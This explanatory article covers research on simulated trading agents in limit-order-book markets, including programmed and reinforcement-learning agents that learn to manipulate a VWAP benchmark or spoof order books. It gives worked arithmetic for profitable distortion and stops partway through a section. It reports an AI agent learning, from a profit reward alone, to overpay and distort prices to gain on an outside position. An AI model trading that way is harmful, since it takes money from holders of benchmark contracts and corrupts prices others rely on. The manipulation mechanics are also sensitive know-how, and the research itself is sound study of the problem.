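# Simulated Trading Agents That Learn to Manipulate Benchmarks and Linked Markets

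## How can a trader gain by losing money in a market?

Simulated trading agents are computer programs that buy and sell in an artificial market. Economists and computer scientists build them to study conduct such as price manipulation, which is hard to observe in a real market and illegal to try there. Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have placed a learning program in such a market, rewarded it for profit, and watched whether it learned to distort prices.

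In the main case, the trader also holds a position outside the market where it loses money. Suppose it holds contracts that pay more when the average price in that market rises. With enough of these contracts, it can buy at prices that are too high, lose money on every purchase and still profit overall, because its purchases raise the average. This is called cross-market manipulation, which means distorting the price in one market to profit from a position in another market or instrument. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012) divide such schemes into a trigger (an intentional act, such as trading at a loss), a nexus (the price that the act moves) and a target (the position elsewhere that gains from the move).

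### How orders make a price

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2013). A limit order is an offer to trade a stated quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody accepts it at once, it waits in the book until someone does or its owner cancels it. A market order names no price and trades immediately against the best offers waiting. The best bid is the highest price at which anyone is waiting to buy, the best ask is the lowest price at which anyone is waiting to sell, and the midpoint between them is commonly used as "the price".

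*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) gives an example of a small order book. Buyers bid for three units at 100, four at 99 and six at 98, and sellers offer two units at 101, five at 102 and six at 103. A market order to buy four units would take both units at 101 and two at 102, for a total of 406. The best ask would then be 102, and the midpoint would rise from 100.5 to 101. That rise is price impact, the change in price caused by one's own trading.

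Price impact is normally a cost to the trader. If the same trader immediately sold the four units back into this book, three would sell at 100 and one at 99, for a total of 399 and a loss of 7 on the round trip (a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holding). *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies an exception, a market where prices respond to trades in a way that makes a well-chosen round trip profitable by itself. In other markets, a trader who moves the price needs another source of gain, which a benchmark can provide.

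### Benchmarks and the positions tied to them

A benchmark is a published number, such as a closing price or reference rate, that determines what a contract pays. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2018) gives the example of the CME Feeder Cattle Index, which measures the average sale price per pound of cattle in the United States over the past seven days. When a futures contract on the index expires, the buying side receives 50,000 times the index in cash, and the selling side owes the same amount. If the index rises by one cent, the buying side receives $500 more per contract.

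That contract is a benchmark-linked position, a holding outside the market whose value rises or falls with the benchmark. The letter ψ (psi) stands for the number of units in it, so one cattle contract has a ψ of 50,000. A negative ψ means that the holder gains when the benchmark falls. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, write the trader's overall result as a sum:

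total surplus = market surplus + ψ × benchmark

Market surplus is a trader's gain from trading in the market alone. A trader gains from manipulation when it raises their profit outside that market by more than it reduces their market surplus.

Banks supplied the inputs to LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs. LIBOR ended on 30 September 2024, and the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) puts the contracts that once referred to it at an estimated $400 trillion. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, explains in *Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014) that the 4pm London currency fixing takes its rates for the major currencies from actual trades. A bank could try to shift LIBOR by submitting a different number, but to shift a benchmark built from trades, somebody has to trade, or get others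 to trade, at different prices. This makes manipulation more expensive, though Shearer and colleagues stress that it remains possible.

A common benchmark calculated from trades is the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. It is the total money exchanged in a period divided by the number of units traded, so larger trades affect it more. Shearer and colleagues chose it for their simulation because Duffie and Dworczak had found it fairly robust and unbiased in earlier theoretical work.

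### A worked example

Take an asset worth 100 per unit. During the benchmark window, 100 trades of one unit each take place at an average price of 100. A trader with a benchmark-linked position now adds ten purchases at 105. The money that changes hands comes to 10,000 plus 1,050, and the number of units to 110, so

VWAP = 11,050 / 110 ≈ 100.45

The trader paid 1,050 for units worth 1,000, so it is down 50 in the market. Each unit of its benchmark-linked position gained about 0.45, so it needs 110 units to recover the loss. If the position is 200 units (ψ = 200), the trader gains about 91 on it and is 41 ahead overall. If ψ is 50, the trader gains about 23 and is 27 behind.

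The 110 has nothing to do with the price of 105. Write *V* for the number of units that others trade, *q* for the number that the manipulator buys and *d* for the overpayment on each. The trading loss is *qd*. The VWAP rises by *qd* / (*V* + *q*). The net gain is therefore

*qd* × (ψ / (*V* + *q*) − 1)

which is positive exactly when ψ exceeds *V* + *q*, the total volume in the window. The overpayment scales the profit or the loss but cannot turn one into the other.

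| Price of the ten purchases | Trading loss | VWAP | Break-even ψ | Net gain if ψ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10 | 100.09 | 110 | 8 |
| 105 | 50 | 100.45 | 110 | 41 |
| 120 | 200 | 101.82 | 110 | 164 |

The average spreads any overpayment evenly over the 110 units traded, so each unit of ψ earns back 1/110 of it.

Above the break-even point, a larger overpayment always increases the trader's profit, and the formula itself sets no limit on the overpayment. The number of purchases does have a best value, because each further purchase costs as much as the last but raises the average by less. With a ψ of 400 and 100 units of other trade, the best number of purchases is 100.

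These figures assume that other traders' prices and volume stay the same, but in a working market they would change. If other traders took the purchases as good news and paid 0.1 more on average, the benchmark would rise further at no cost to the manipulator, and the break-even position would drop to about 92 units. If the high price drew out another 40 trades at 100, the total volume and the break-even position would both rise to 150 units. A trader also can't simply choose to pay 105, because a buyer in a limit order book gets the cheapest waiting offer first. The trader must either buy up all the offers below 105 or wait with a bid of 105 when nobody is selling for less.

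This result also depends on the benchmark being a VWAP. If the benchmark were a median and all 100 ordinary trades had taken place at exactly 100, the median of the 110 prices would still be 100, and the manipulator would have spent 50 for no gain. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which administers the currency fixing, uses a median in its calculation, over a five-minute window.

A trader could plausibly hold a position larger than the whole volume of trade in the window. Zhang notes that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trade that determines the benchmark. He does not conclude that all such markets are easy to manipulate, because in his model traders have little incentive to do so as long as the underlying market is competitive enough, with no single trader accounting for much of the demand.

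### Moving a price by spoofing

The trader in the example moves the benchmark by trading, but orders that never trade can also move a price. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, classifies it as quote-based rather than trade-based manipulation and describes the sequence. A trader who wants to buy places a modest buy order at the best bid and a large sell order on the other side of the book. Other traders see the large sell order, expect the price to fall and hurry to sell. One of them sells to the waiting buy order, and the spoofer then cancels the large sell order.

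The trick depends on how other traders respond to the order book, which can be measured in trading data. Cartea and colleagues measure the tilt of the book as the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two. With 300 units bid and 100 offered, the tilt is +0.5, which they class as buy-heavy. A spoof order to sell another 800 units changes it to −0.5, or sell-heavy. In Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023, market orders to sell arrived about 0.06 times per second when the book was buy-heavy and about 0.6 times per second when it was sell-heavy. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, state that spoofing can work only to the extent that traders use the order book to make their decisions.

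Overpaying for ten units costs 50 for certain, whereas a spoof order costs nothing if its owner cancels it before somebody trades with it. But a cancelled order never enters a VWAP, so a spoofer can move such a benchmark only indirectly, by changing the prices at which others trade.

### How a program learns to trade

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action from each observation. During training, the agent runs through many simulated trading periods, and the policy is adjusted so that actions that led to a higher total reward become more likely.

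Cheridito and Weiss give their agent the legitimate task of selling a block of shares within a set time. Its observations include the best bid and ask, the volumes waiting near them, the recent flow of orders, the time and the number of shares it has left. It chooses how many of those shares to sell immediately by market order, how many to offer at each of several prices, and how many to hold back. Its reward is the cash it takes in, compared with what the same shares would have fetched at the opening bid.

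An agent that only repeated what had worked so far would never find anything better, so during training it also explores by deliberately trying other actions. Cheridito and Weiss have their agent draw each action at random from a distribution whose spread they narrow during training. Several of the manipulation studies instead use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits continuous actions such as prices and quantities. A DDPG policy gives one action for each observation, so exploration comes from random noise added during training.

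Nothing in this procedure refers to manipulation or fairness. The agent's behavior depends on whether its reward includes the benchmark-linked position. In the earlier example of 100 trades at 100, an exploring agent with a ψ of 200 might happen to buy one unit at 105. If its reward is market surplus, it receives −5 and will tend to avoid such purchases. If its reward is total surplus, the same purchase also brings in about 9.9 through the benchmark, for a net reward of about 4.9, and the agent will tend to repeat it.

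In practice the signal is weaker than that. The agent takes the loss when it buys but gets the gain only when the window closes, and by then everyone else's random trades have also moved the average. The agent needs many repetitions to separate the effect of one purchase from this noise. It must also be able to make the purchase. If the researchers had capped its bids at 100, no amount of training would have led it to overpay.

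### Why the market is artificial

Many researchers train such agents on recordings of real order books. Cheridito and Weiss point out that one can work out from historical data which waiting orders a new order would have used up, but not how other participants would have responded. That response matters a great deal in manipulation, and spoofing works entirely through it.

The alternative is an agent-based simulation, an artificial market in which each trader is a separate program following its own rule. Most traders are background traders, which have ordinary reasons to trade and no position linked to the benchmark. A common type is the zero-intelligence trader, which does not learn and sets its price a random margin away from its valuation. If it values a unit at 100 and draws a margin of 2, it bids 98 when buying and asks 102 when selling.

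In a real market, an investigator who sees a purchase at 105 has to guess whether the buyer was manipulating, mistaken or in a hurry. In the simulation, the researcher sets ψ and therefore knows the motive, which Shearer and colleagues give as a reason for their approach. The researcher can also run the same market again without the manipulator, or with the manipulator's ψ set to zero, and attribute the difference in prices to the manipulation. However, the other traders are also simulated, so an agent that learns to exploit them is exploiting programmed rules that may not resemble how real traders behave.

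### Three levels of discovery

"The agent manipulated the market" can describe very different findings, depending on how much of the method came from the researchers.

At the first level, researchers program the manipulation themselves. Wang and Wellman wrote a spoofer that keeps a large buy order one price step below the best bid and replaces it whenever the best bid moves. Shearer and colleagues at the University of Michigan wrote a benchmark manipulator that shifts its offers by a set amount in the direction that favours its position. These experiments measure what manipulation does to a market, but they cannot show that an agent would discover it on its own.

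At the second level, manipulation is a ready-made action, and the agent learns when to use it. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave their trader four honest actions (buy or sell either of two contracts), a manipulative version of each, and the option of doing nothing. "Manipulative buy" stands for a whole spoofing sequence: a large fake sell order, its cancellation, and a purchase at the improved price. The model also fixes in advance how that sequence affects the market, so the agent learns only whether manipulation is worth its costs in a given situation. This is a real question about incentives, but Tsaknaki and colleagues object that the model assumes the mechanism of manipulation instead of having the agent learn it.

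At the third level, the agent can place only ordinary orders and must combine them to manipulate the market. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent chooses only how much to buy or sell at each step. In Cartea and colleagues' model, the agent spoofs by placing a large limit order and, one step later, a limit order on the opposite side. Either order would be unremarkable alone, and the model has no separate action for spoofing. Cartea and colleagues derive their main results by working out the best policy mathematically, so the results apply to any algorithm that finds that policy but do not show how easily a particular algorithm would find it.

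These levels describe where the method came from, not the motive. A researcher who adds ψ times the benchmark to an agent's reward gives it a reason to manipulate, even if the agent has to work out every trade itself. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) compares two kinds of manipulator with that motive. One follows a programmed zero-intelligence rule, and the other learns its strategy through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy.

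## What happens when a simulated trader is programmed to move a benchmark?

The programmed benchmark manipulator comes from the 2019 model by Shearer and colleagues. Shearer and Rauterberg later used that model as the baseline for an experiment in which they added a learning agent.

### The market

The simulated market is designed much like the one Wang and Wellman built to study spoofing. Ten background traders and one manipulator trade a single security through a limit order book for 10,000 time steps, and every order is for one unit.

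The security has a true value, called the fundamental, which starts at 100,000 and changes at every step:

*r*ₜ = max{0, κ*r̄* + (1 − κ)*r*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ}

Here *r*ₜ is the fundamental at step *t*, *r̄* is its long-run mean of 100,000, and *u*ₜ is a random shock that averages zero. The parameter κ (kappa) sets the strength of mean reversion, the fundamental's pull towards its mean. It is 0.05, so the fundamental closes on average 5% of its gap to the mean at each step, moving from 102,000 to 101,900, for example.

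Each trader arrives at random, at a rate of 0.005 per step, and so gets about 50 turns in a run. On each turn, the trader observes the fundamental with a random error and updates its estimate of the security's final value. It withdraws its previous order if nobody has accepted it, then submits a new one, which is equally likely to be a buy or a sell.

Traders would have little reason to trade if they all valued the security identically, so the simulation gives each one private values, which are the extra amounts that successive units are worth to that trader. It draws 20 values for each trader from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 2,236, then sorts them so that each further unit is worth less than the last. A trader can own or owe at most ten units.

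Suppose a zero-intelligence trader expects a final value of 100,000 and has a private value of 1,500 for its next unit, so it values that unit at 101,500. It draws a random margin between 0 and 1,000, and if the margin is 400, it bids 101,100. It will accept a smaller margin if it can trade immediately, and a parameter η (eta) sets the fraction of the margin it requires. With an η of 0.8, the trader accepts an existing offer to sell at 101,180, because the gain of 320 is 80% of 400.

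A trader's market surplus at the end of the run is its net cash plus the final value of its holdings, including the private values. The benchmark is the VWAP of all trades in the run, which equals the average trade price because every trade is for one unit.

### The manipulator's rule

The manipulator has private values and noisy observations like the other traders, but it also receives ψ times the benchmark, with ψ set to either 40 or −40. With a ψ of 40 and a benchmark near 100,000, that payment is about 4 million. The manipulator would receive nearly all of it even if it traded normally, so its incentive to manipulate is the extra 40 it receives for each point it adds to the benchmark.

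The manipulator first calculates a price as a background trader would, then shifts it by a fixed offset, ε (epsilon), upward if ψ is positive and downward if ψ is negative. With an offset of 2,500 and a positive ψ, the buyer in the example would bid 103,600 instead of 101,100. The higher bid is 2,100 more than the unit is worth to the buyer. If somebody is already offering to sell for less, the manipulator pays only that lower price. Otherwise its bid stays in the order book, and the next willing seller receives the full 103,600.

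The manipulator also raises its asking price by 2,500 when it sells, so it sells less often but at higher prices. Its costs therefore come partly from buying units for more than they are worth to it and partly from missing profitable sales.

Shearer and colleagues allowed offsets of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. With an offset of zero, the manipulator trades exactly like a background trader with an η of 0.8. Including zero meant that the researchers programmed the method of manipulation without assuming it would be profitable.

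### Finding an equilibrium by simulation

Whether an offset is profitable depends on how the other traders behave, and they may behave differently once a manipulator is present. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The usual method starts from known payoffs for every combination. Those payoffs are hard to write down for a market with random arrivals, noisy information and an order book, but a researcher can estimate them by running the simulation many times.

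This approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates it with an auction game in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. In each auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A strategy is the fraction of a good's value that a player bids, which can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of every distinct strategy profile, which is a choice of one strategy for each player, and averaged the payoffs. The table gives one player's average payoff when the other two use the same strategy.

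| The other two both bid | Payoff from bidding 0.3 | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Payoff from bidding 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If all three players bid 0.3, each earns 51.5, and a player who switched to 0.5 would earn 44.2. Nobody gains by switching, so this profile is an equilibrium. If all three bid 0.7, each earns 22.0 but could earn 29.9 by switching to 0.5, so this profile is not an equilibrium.

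The middle row shows why the number of simulations matters. When everyone bids 0.5, a player gains just 0.1 by switching to 0.3, and a little sampling error could reverse that. In a separate test on 100 random auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria after 100 simulations per profile, and the number fell steadily as they increased the simulations to 1,000. Shearer and colleagues ran at least 50,000 for each profile. Even with more runs, an equilibrium is only stable against the strategies on the list, and a player might still gain from a strategy left off it.

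In the benchmark study, the background traders could choose an η of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0, and the manipulator chose its offset. The researchers searched small sets of strategies for candidate equilibria, then checked whether any trader would gain by switching to a strategy outside the set. They continued until they had tested every candidate.

Even these short lists produce a large game. Ten background traders can divide themselves among five strategies in 1,001 ways, counting only how many traders use each one, and the five offsets bring the total to 5,005 profiles. At 50,000 runs each, a complete table would take about 250 million runs. Shearer and colleagues therefore approximated the market by a game with three background traders and one manipulator. To test a change of strategy, they let one of the ten background traders switch alone while the other nine moved in three groups of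 three, which left only 175 combinations.

The technique comes from *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012). An older method moved players only in blocs, so it could not measure whether a single player would gain by switching strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would. The new method identifies such an equilibrium exactly if every player in a role uses the same strategy. Otherwise it gives an approximation whose quality varies with the game. Wiedenbeck and Wellman reduced 12-player games to four players and measured how far the equilibrium strategies were from those of the full game, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and about 1.4 is the largest possible distance. The average distance was 0.02 in games about choosing uncongested facilities and 0.64 in games about extending credit. None of the test games was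 a trading market, so these results give little indication of how large the error is in the benchmark study.

### The offset that the manipulator chose

In every setting they examined, Shearer and colleagues found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used an offset of 2,500. This is 2.5% of the security's mean value and more than the largest margin any background trader asks for. Manipulation was therefore better for the trader than honest trading, and an offset of 2,500 was at least as good as one of 5,000.

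In the previous section's worked example, a larger overpayment always raised the profit once ψ was above the break-even point. Here a higher bid does not always lead to a higher payment, and a seller who asks 5,000 extra will rarely find a buyer. These are plausible reasons for the smaller offset, but the best value could lie anywhere between 1,000 and 5,000, because the manipulator had no other options in that range.

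The earlier break-even rule, which required ψ to exceed the number of units traded, also helps to explain why 40 units could be enough. Eleven traders with about 50 orders each could make at most about 275 trades, but they probably make far fewer, because two background traders trade only when both expect to gain, and each trade uses up some of the possible gains. A run with fewer than 40 trades satisfies the rule. The rule is only a rough guide here, because a background trader who sells a unit to the manipulator then values its remaining units more highly, which can raise the prices of later trades.

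The settings combined two directions of manipulation with three market environments, which differed in how much the fundamental moved at each step and how accurately traders observed it.

| Environment | Standard deviation of each shock | Standard deviation of observation error |
|---|---|---|
| Low shock, high noise | 316 | 31,623 |
| Medium shock, medium noise | 707 | 1,000 |
| High shock, low noise | 1,000 | 32 |

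Mean reversion makes these markets more alike than they look. Traders estimate the fundamental at the end of the run, and a gap of 2,000 from the mean shrinks on average to about 12 over 100 steps. By the published formulas, a trader with more than 100 steps left should expect a final value very close to 100,000, whatever it has just observed. The shocks and errors affect its estimate much only in roughly the last 1% of the run. The same offset winning in all three environments is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears from the table.

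### Who gains and who loses

To measure the effect of manipulation, Shearer and colleagues compared equilibria in which the trader manipulates with equilibria in which it does not. The background traders could settle on different strategies in the two cases, so the comparison allows for some adjustment on their part. The directions of change were:

| Party | Gain from trading | Gain from the benchmark | Overall |
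|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Background traders together | Rises | None | Rises |
| All 11 traders together | Falls | Rises | Rises |

For example, suppose the manipulator has a ψ of 40 and values its next unit at 100,000. A background trader offers a unit for 101,300 that it values at 100,800. An honest buyer with the same valuation as the manipulator would refuse. With an offset of 2,500, the manipulator is willing to pay at least 101,500, so it accepts the offer and loses 1,300, while the seller gains 500.

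Together they are 800 worse off, because the unit has gone from someone who valued it at 100,800 to someone who values it at 100,000. A market becomes less efficient when trades cause losses like this. Trading normally moves units towards the people who value them most, but the manipulator is paying people to trade in the other direction.

Suppose the run has 25 other trades, at an average price of 100,000. The purchase at 101,300 raises the VWAP by 50, which earns the manipulator 2,000 on its 40 units and leaves it 700 ahead after its loss on the purchase. Whoever holds the other side of those 40 units loses 2,000. Of that amount, 700 goes to the manipulator, 500 goes to the seller, and 800 is lost through the inefficient trade.

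The simulation does not include the holder of the opposite position in the benchmark contract. Shearer and colleagues infer that holder's loss by assuming that the contract only transfers money, so one side loses whatever the other gains. That is a safe assumption about the payments on a cash-settled contract. It also explains how the 11 traders' total surplus can rise while their trading becomes less efficient, because the increase comes from people outside the market.

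The harm may extend beyond the contract. Shearer and colleagues note that manipulation makes a benchmark less useful to people who use it to limit their financial risks. A distorted LIBOR could also have led banks to lend at rates that did not reflect their customers' risk.

### Why nobody in the market resists

As a group, the background traders earn more when the manipulator is active because it overpays them, and they hold nothing that depends on the benchmark. Even if they noticed its unusual prices, avoiding it would cost them money.

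This result is for the ten traders together, so some of them could still lose. A background trader who mostly wants to buy has to compete with the manipulator's high bids and may pay more or miss out. The traders could choose only how readily to accept waiting offers, and could not refuse or report a particular counterparty. The finding that they have no reason to resist therefore comes from their profits, not from any decision they made about resisting.

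Even so, the pattern would be a problem for anyone who relies on complaints to detect manipulation. The people who see the odd trades profit from them on the whole, and the people who lose may never trade in that market. The organisations that publish benchmarks also may not guard them as carefully as the public would want. Shearer and colleagues argue that these organisations often face little competition and bear only a small part of the cost of a bad benchmark. LIBOR began as a reference for banks' own lending and became central to a huge derivatives market, yet it brought no direct revenue to the banks that supplied its inputs.

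### What the programmed rule leaves open

The experiment varied the sign of the outside position but not its size. It therefore shows that a position of 40 units was enough to make manipulation profitable in this market, but not how small a position would still be enough.

Shearer and colleagues also note that they tested only one simple benchmark, and that others might be easier or harder to manipulate than a VWAP. They list sampling error and the reduction to three background traders as further sources of uncertainty.

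Their other main reservation is that the manipulator adds the same offset to every order, regardless of how full the order book is or how much time is left in the run. A better manipulator might save its money for moments when a trade would move the average most, or stop buying when sellers ask too much. They suggested developing one that takes the state of the market into account, which a learning agent can do.

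## What did a learning agent do in the same market?

A trading agent trained by deep reinforcement learning also learned to manipulate the benchmark, although nobody had programmed it to shift its prices. Shearer and Rauterberg replaced the manipulator with this agent, while the background traders still followed their zero-intelligence rules. They circulated the work in 2022, and it appeared in 2023 at ICAIF, a conference on AI in finance.

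Michael Wellman, the Michigan computer scientist who worked on the earlier model, told senators that his group had shown that an AI could learn by itself to manipulate a benchmark, "given only the objective of seeking profit" (Wellman, 2023, *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*). In this experiment, "profit" included the payoff of the benchmark-linked position.

As in the 2019 study, the manipulator earned less from trading and more from the benchmark, and trading as a whole became less efficient. Shearer and Rauterberg's abstract reports these effects for programmed and learned manipulation together, without amounts, so it does not show how much more the learned strategy earned than the programmed strategy with an offset of 2,500, or how far it moved the benchmark.

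### What the agent received

The agent could place only ordinary buy and sell orders, and no rule tied its prices to whether its outside position was long or short. The researchers created the incentive to manipulate by including its gains on the benchmark in its reward.

They also rewarded the agent for those gains immediately, which makes learning easier. Suppose 20 trades have taken place at an average price of 100,000. An agent with a ψ of 40 now pays 102,100 for a unit that is worth 100,000 to it. This raises the running average by 100, so the agent immediately receives 4,000 for the benchmark and loses 2,100 on the purchase. If the 4,000 came only at the end of the run, the agent would have to work out which of its 50 or so orders had earned the money.

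Part of that early reward disappears later. If nine more trades take place at 100,000, the average falls back to 100,070 and the agent returns 1,200 of the 4,000. It keeps 2,800, exactly what it would have received from a single payment at the end. In general, if *B*₀ is a starting value for the benchmark and *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on are its values after each trade, the payments add up to

ψ(*B*₁ − *B*₀) + ψ(*B*₂ − *B*₁) + … + ψ(*B*ₙ − *B*ₙ₋₁) = ψ(*B*ₙ − *B*₀)

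All the values in between cancel, so rewarding the agent at each step changes when it gets the money but not the total, provided that it gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones. Many reinforcement-learning programs discount later rewards slightly. Such an agent would slightly overvalue early purchases, because it would count the 4,000 in full but discount the later losses.

### The actor and the critic

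The simplest kind of reinforcement learning uses a lookup table. Each row is a situation, each column is an action, and each entry is the average total reward that followed. The agent picks the action with the highest entry in its row.

Such a table would be impractical in this market. An agent might observe only the time left, its own holdings, the best bid, the best ask and the benchmark so far. Its holdings can take 21 values, from ten units owed to ten units owned. If the table divides each of the other four observations into 20 ranges, it needs 3.36 million rows. With 11 possible prices to choose from, it has about 37 million entries. At 50 turns per run, the agent would need about 740,000 runs to try every entry once, even if it could spread its attempts evenly. One attempt per entry would be far too few because prices are so noisy.

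A table also treats neighbouring entries as unrelated, so an agent might learn that bidding 2,400 above its usual price is profitable and still have a blank entry for 2,500. A neural network avoids this problem. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and adjusting them to correct the estimate for one price also changes the estimates for similar prices.

DDPG uses two such networks. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced the method for problems such as controlling simulated robots, where an action is an amount of force. A force, like a price, can take any value in a range, so there is no short list of moves to choose from. DDPG learned competitive policies for all the test tasks from measurements such as joint angles, using the same network structure and settings throughout.

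One network, the critic, estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a particular action and then follows its current policy. The other network, the actor, is that policy.

The critic learns by comparing its estimates with what happens next. Write *Q*(*o*, *a*) for its estimate after observation *o* and action *a*, and μ(*o*) for the action that the actor would choose. After each step, the training program moves *Q*(*o*, *a*) towards

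*r* + γ*Q*(*o*′, μ(*o*′))

where *r* is the reward just received, *o*′ is the next observation and γ (gamma) is the discount on later rewards, usually a little below 1. For example, suppose the critic's estimate for a bid was 500. The agent then receives 200, and the critic's estimate for the new situation is 450. With no discount, the two add up to 650, so the program raises the original estimate from 500 part of the way towards 650.

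The actor learns from the slope of the critic's estimate. If the estimate is 500 for a bid of 101,100 and 520 for a bid of 101,110, each extra point on the bid is worth about 2. The program adjusts the actor's weights so that the actor bids slightly higher in similar situations. The slope gives the direction of improvement, so the program doesn't have to compare all possible prices.

Two other techniques keep the training stable. The program stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive market steps are too similar to learn from in order. It also calculates the 650 in the example with older, slowly changing copies of both networks. Otherwise, every correction to the critic would immediately shift its target.

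DDPG critics tend to overestimate the value of some actions, and the actor will move towards a price the critic overvalues as if it were profitable. A strange bid by a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the bid is profitable. To find out whether it is, researchers have to switch off the exploration noise, run the finished policy many times and add up what it earns.

### Why a small distortion is easy to find

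A simple piece of arithmetic, separate from the experiment's findings, helps to explain why this kind of training leads to manipulation so readily.

For example, a buyer might value a unit at 100 and make a single bid for it. The buyer doesn't know the seller's lowest acceptable price, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110. A bid of 95 has a 25% chance of success and gains 5 if it succeeds, so it earns 1.25 on average, more than any other bid. A bid of 96 succeeds 30% of the time but gains only 4, for an average of 1.20.

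Moving the bid from 95 to 96 therefore costs 0.05, while moving it a tenth as far, to 95.1, costs only a hundredth as much, 0.0005. At the best honest bid, the buyer has already balanced the benefit of a lower price against that of trading more often, so a slight change in either direction makes almost no difference.

The benchmark doesn't have this property. Suppose it is the VWAP of this trade and 100 others, which average 95 because most traders value the asset less than this buyer does. A successful bid of 95.1 raises the VWAP by about 0.001, and a successful bid of 96 raises it by about 0.01, so the effect is roughly in proportion to the shift. For a buyer who also has a benchmark-linked position of ten units, the average results are:

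| Bid | Gain from trading | Gain from the benchmark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.2500 | 0 | 1.2500 |
| 95.1 | 1.2495 | 0.0025 | 1.2520 |
| 95.25 | 1.2469 | 0.0065 | 1.2534 |
| 96 | 1.2000 | 0.0297 | 1.2297 |

A whole point is too much for such a small position, but a quarter of a point is profitable.

In general, let *d* be a small change in price from the best honest policy. It costs about *cd*² in trading and moves the benchmark by about *sd*, where *c* and *s* are constants that depend on the market. The net gain is

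ψ*sd* − *cd*²

which is largest when *d* = ψ*s* / 2*c*. In the example *c* is 0.05 and *s* is about 0.0025, which gives a best shift of about 0.25. If ψ is negative, so is the best shift. As long as neither ψ nor *s* is zero, some distortion is profitable.

The break-even rule from the worked example at the start, where the position had to exceed the total volume of trade, does not apply to this buyer. Its position is only ten units, far below the 101 trades here. The earlier trader went out of its way to buy units for more than they were worth, so it lost money from the first penny of overpayment. The buyer here was going to bid anyway and gives up only a small part of an existing gain.

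The old rule applies again if the other 100 trades average 100, exactly the buyer's valuation. A higher bid then means a higher price if it succeeds, but also a greater chance of adding a below-average trade to the VWAP. These two effects cancel close to a bid of 95, so *s* is zero and 95 remains the best bid for any positive position below 101 units. The traders in the Michigan simulation have private values, so what a unit is worth to them usually differs from the average price, and an *s* of exactly zero is unlikely.

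The same formula roughly describes the Michigan market. Suppose each point of offset raises the benchmark by 0.05 and *c* is 0.0004. These values are invented so that the best offset for a position of 40 units is 2,500, which the programmed manipulator used. The last column shows which of the five programmed offsets (0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000) would be best.

| ψ | Best offset | Net gain | Best programmed offset |
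|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 125 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 625 | 156 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 625 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

With a position of two units, the programmed manipulator would trade honestly because even its smallest offset is too large. An agent that can choose any price would distort the price by 125. An experiment that allows only a few offsets can therefore make small positions look harmless when they are harmless only for traders limited to those offsets.

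DDPG follows the slope of the agent's total surplus, which is already positive at the honest policy. With a ψ of 40, the slope there is 2 per point of offset. If the program raises the offset by 100 times the slope at each update, the offset goes from 0 to 200, then to 384, then to 553, and after 50 updates it is within 40 points of 2,500. Every step increases the agent's total surplus, so it can learn to manipulate without a plan and without first going through a period of losses.

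The slope is much harder to detect in a noisy market. Suppose a run has 25 trades and their prices typically vary by about 1,000. The average then varies by about 200 from run to run, and the payment on 40 units by about 8,000. An offset of 100 improves the agent's result by only 196. A researcher would need about 13,000 runs with the offset and as many without it to distinguish that improvement from luck, using a threshold of two standard errors. For an offset of 2,500, about 80 of each would be enough. An agent that explores with larger price changes should therefore find the right direction sooner, but it also makes more costly mistakes while it learns.

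The argument assumes smoothness, meaning that small changes in price cause small changes in trading profit and in the benchmark. Real rules can break this assumption. If the buyer in the first table could bid only in whole points, it would stay at 95 rather than move to 96. A median benchmark may not move after a small distortion. The argument also assumes that the trader has something to gain from honest trading, since otherwise it has no best honest price to start from.

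### What the agent could do that the programmed rule could not

A learning agent can also vary the size of the distortion from moment to moment, whereas the programmed manipulator added 2,500 to every price. That fixed amount could be clumsy in one kind of trade.

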